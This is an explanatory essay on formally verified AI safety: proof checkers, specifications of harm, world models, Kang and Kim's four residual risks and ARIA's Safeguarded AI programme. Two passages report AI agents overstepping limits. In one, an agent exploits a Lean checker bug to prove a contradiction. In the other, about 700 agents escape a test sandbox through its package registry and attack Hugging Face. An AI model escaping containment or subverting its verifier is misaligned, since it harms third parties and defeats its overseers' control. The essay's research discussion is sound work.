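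A reader can therefore accept a proof that is far too long to read and comes from an untrusted source, much as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted. There are other examples. Kang and Kim (2026) report in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 mathematical problems and in October released more than 700 manuscripts, many of them with Lean versions. It is now much harder to argue that safety proofs are impractical because experts would need years to write them.

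Unless NP equals coNP, some safe neural networks have no short certificate of safety, so even a better search using AI can't find one. Kang and Kim also prove that adding a statistical model to a proof checker doesn't let it decide undecidable questions, however well the model guesses. A model that guesses well finds more proofs within a given search limit, but when it finds none, the user still can't tell whether the system is unsafe, has no proof, or has a proof that a longer search would have found.

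The Riemann hypothesis also had an agreed statement long before it had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a version for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before Alpöge's release. The hypothesis concerns a function that mathematicians have defined exactly, so the proof needs no model of the outside world. A proof that an AI system is safe in a hospital would need a definition of harm that people accept and an accurate description of the hospital, and an AI that proves theorems a thousand times faster would not by itself supply either.

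### Writing a specification of harm

Engineers routinely write safety specifications for controllers and ordinary software. It is easy to specify that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, or that a robot must stay inside a marked area. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with such cases, where the work would be useful even if the larger plan failed.

It is much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from the network's weights.

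A measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking harm once it becomes a target, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. For example, a hospital scheduling system required to keep recorded complications below a limit could do so by turning away the sickest patients, even though more people would then die at home. A more capable system will find more of these loopholes, and a proof that it meets the limit would still be valid when it uses them.

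Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't remove the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different accounts of what people want. A learned specification may also be a neural network that nobody can inspect, which brings back the original difficulty.

They reply that the difficulty is not special to their approach, because most approaches to AI safety have to define the desired behaviour somehow. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. That reply is partly fair, but testing a system can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought to define, whereas a proof covers only what its specification mentions.

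### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Critics can object that the world is too complex and chaotic for any model to support a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

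(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in ten thousand, the formula gives about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Limiting how long a system runs before someone verifies it again therefore strengthens the guarantee. However, the formula needs a trustworthy value for ε, and a developer who has overlooked a way the system could fail will probably set it too low.

Human behaviour is hard to predict, so one proposal is for the model to list a set of possible actions without giving them probabilities. The verifier must then prove that the system is safe for every action in the set, as the reachability bound does for every policy. This avoids a false prediction, but it can make useful systems impossible to certify. For example, if a person may step in front of a household robot at any moment, perhaps only a very slow robot could be proved safe.

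Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the AI's knowledge might exist only in weights that nobody can audit. An attacker also needs to predict only how one plan will unfold, whereas a proof has to cover everything the system might do.

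Proponents' most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A regulator can then dispute a particular assumption, and the developer can monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup when observations contradict the model. A self-driving car needs such a backup because turning off its controller in traffic would be dangerous.

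### Joining a network's certificate to a proof about its program

The specification and the world model are much easier to write for a small machine. Suppose a neural network controls the flow of water into a tank that holds 100 litres. Every minute a program measures the level and the network decides how much to add. Methods such as proof trees or bound propagation could establish two facts about the network:

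- It never adds more than 10 litres.
- It adds at most 2 litres when the level is between 90 and 100.

The world model says that the outlet removes at least 2 litres a minute whenever the level is 90 or more.

If the level is below 90 litres, it will still be below 100 a minute later, even if nothing drains. If it is between 90 and 100, the outlet removes at least as much as the network adds, so the level does not rise. A tank that starts with at most 100 litres will therefore hold at most 100 at every later measurement. "At most 100 litres" is an invariant, meaning it holds at the start and no step can make it false. Kang and Kim describe invariants as the usual way for a finite proof to cover an unlimited number of steps.

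Proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code combines proofs in this way, using facts from the network's certificate in an ordinary proof about the surrounding program. Neither is enough alone, because the certificate doesn't cover the outlet and the program's proof can't establish what the network will output.

The combined proof must also cover the connection between the network and the program, including any conversion of units. If the network takes levels divided by 100, its certificate covers inputs from 0.9 to 1. If the program passes it 95 instead of 0.95, the input is outside that range and the certificate does not apply.

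Some networks do tasks that nobody can describe with two inequalities. For example, nobody can write down exactly which images from a self-driving car's camera contain a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can still specify safety for the whole car, such as by requiring it to keep a certain distance from people. Researchers are developing ways to infer from this requirement what each part has to guarantee. The proof would still need evidence that the camera network meets its guarantee on real streets.

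### Four places where risk remains after a proof

Even a complete proof of safety leaves some things to be taken on trust. In November 2026, Kang and Kim named four places the risk moves to after a checker accepts such a proof.

Proofs of safety depend on the soundness of the verifier. Lean's kernel is small and many people have examined it, but version 4.32.1 fixed a soundness bug that someone had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, found through adversarial testing with AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of these to produce two different proofs of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. An AI that searches for proofs may therefore find a fault in the checker instead of a valid proof, so it matters that several independent checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

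Another is the consistency of the theory, the system of axioms and rules that the proof uses. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that an unsafe program is safe. Consistency is enough for the safety claims that Kang and Kim consider, which state that no run of a program causes a violation. If such a claim were false, some finite run would contain a violation and the theory could prove that this run occurs, so a theory that also proved the program safe would be inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Two of the Lean checkers come with proofs that they never accept a false theorem, but these proofs rely on set theory, whose consistency the reader must accept. In practice, consistency is the least worrying of the four, because mathematicians have studied it for a century.

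The third place is the adequacy of the mathematical definitions, including the specification. The tank's proof shows that the level never exceeds 100 litres. If water splashes over the edge at 98 litres, the definition "at most 100 litres" does not match what the owner meant by "no spill".

The last is the adequacy of the schema, Kang and Kim's term for what ties the symbols in the model to things in the deployed system. The tank's model updates the water level once a minute. If the pump adds its 2 litres in the first few seconds and the outlet takes the whole minute to remove them, a full tank overflows even though every step of the proof is valid.

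Kang and Kim's main example of a bad schema is a security breach in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents on hacking tasks inside an isolated test environment. The agents escaped through the environment's package registry, which supplied software and had limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The environment's designers had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A proof based on the designers' description would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

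Kang and Kim say that developers can share everything except the schema across many proofs. This holds for the checker and the theory but less so for the definitions, because a definition of a safe sandbox is of little use to someone who needs a definition of safe medical advice.

### What the incompleteness result proves

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) argues that any fixed verifier must fail to verify some safe behaviour, even with unlimited computing power. The paper treats a single decision as a string of bits containing the input, the system's output and the policy the output must obey. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million random bits usually has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

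Hasan's theorem concerns statements of the form "this decision complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than n". A sound theory cannot prove any such statement once n is large enough. Suppose a theory proved one for n equal to one million. A short program could list all the theory's proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes a statement of this form for some decision, and print that decision. The program might need 10,000 bits, including a few dozen to write down the number one million. It would then be a 10,000-bit description of a string that was proved to have no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

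The argument is sound, but it limits only proofs of complexity. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that no such theory can establish that a particular string has very high complexity, and adding "complies" to the statement changes little. Hasan's further conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity doesn't follow. Suppose the policy is that a car's speed command must not exceed 30. A decision may contain a million bits of unpredictable camera data and the command 25. Any verifier can confirm that this decision complies by checking that 25 is at most 30, whatever the camera recorded.

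Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each decision. The theorem doesn't apply to these proofs because they only have to show that the decision complies, which doesn't require knowing the decision's complexity. Attaching them adds no logical power, because there is no proof to attach if the theory can't prove that a decision complies.

When safety is a claim about everything a program might ever do, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, and some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given theory. Kang and Kim stress that these limits do not rule out proving a particular program safe. They conclude that engineers should design a system together with its proof, because a system built first may have no proof.

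Proofs about single decisions avoid these limits but may not limit the combined effect of many decisions. A bank's agent might prove that each transfer is below $1,000 and still move $500,000 in 1,000 transfers of $500. To prevent that, the policy has to limit the total, so each proof must also account for the earlier transfers.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has built and changed

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described here. David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, started the programme, which has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

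The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. AI would act only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its proposals. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI operate only in this way.

By late 2025 AI had improved faster than the programme expected. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple stopped a competition to choose a team to train specialised models. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools.

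The programme later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because it had assumed that dangerous AI with both helpful and harmful uses might not become openly available, and events had shown otherwise. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

Ammann's revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that many AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs together. A database would accept a new claim only if it came with a valid proof. Other tools would help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases in a specification. Ammann expects these tools to matter more as proofs become easier to produce, because trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

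ARIA says it is still building and testing the toolkit. Its reported results from physical applications are also preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, and is now working with companies on applications. This groundwork is useful but far from a proved bound on the harm a general-purpose AI could do.

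In cybersecurity, ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. HACMS, a US military research programme, set a precedent on a smaller scale by putting formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, into real vehicles. The components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. People wrote those proofs at great expense, and ARIA wants to learn how much of that work AI can now do.

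None of this obliges a developer to supply a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the law to place the burden of proof on companies developing powerful AI, as it does on companies developing new drugs, and to require hardware makers to block any program without a valid certificate. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than ARIA did in 2024. The programme has therefore shifted to protecting the systems that an AI-assisted attacker might target. A hospital or a power company can adopt these protections without waiting for such an agreement.
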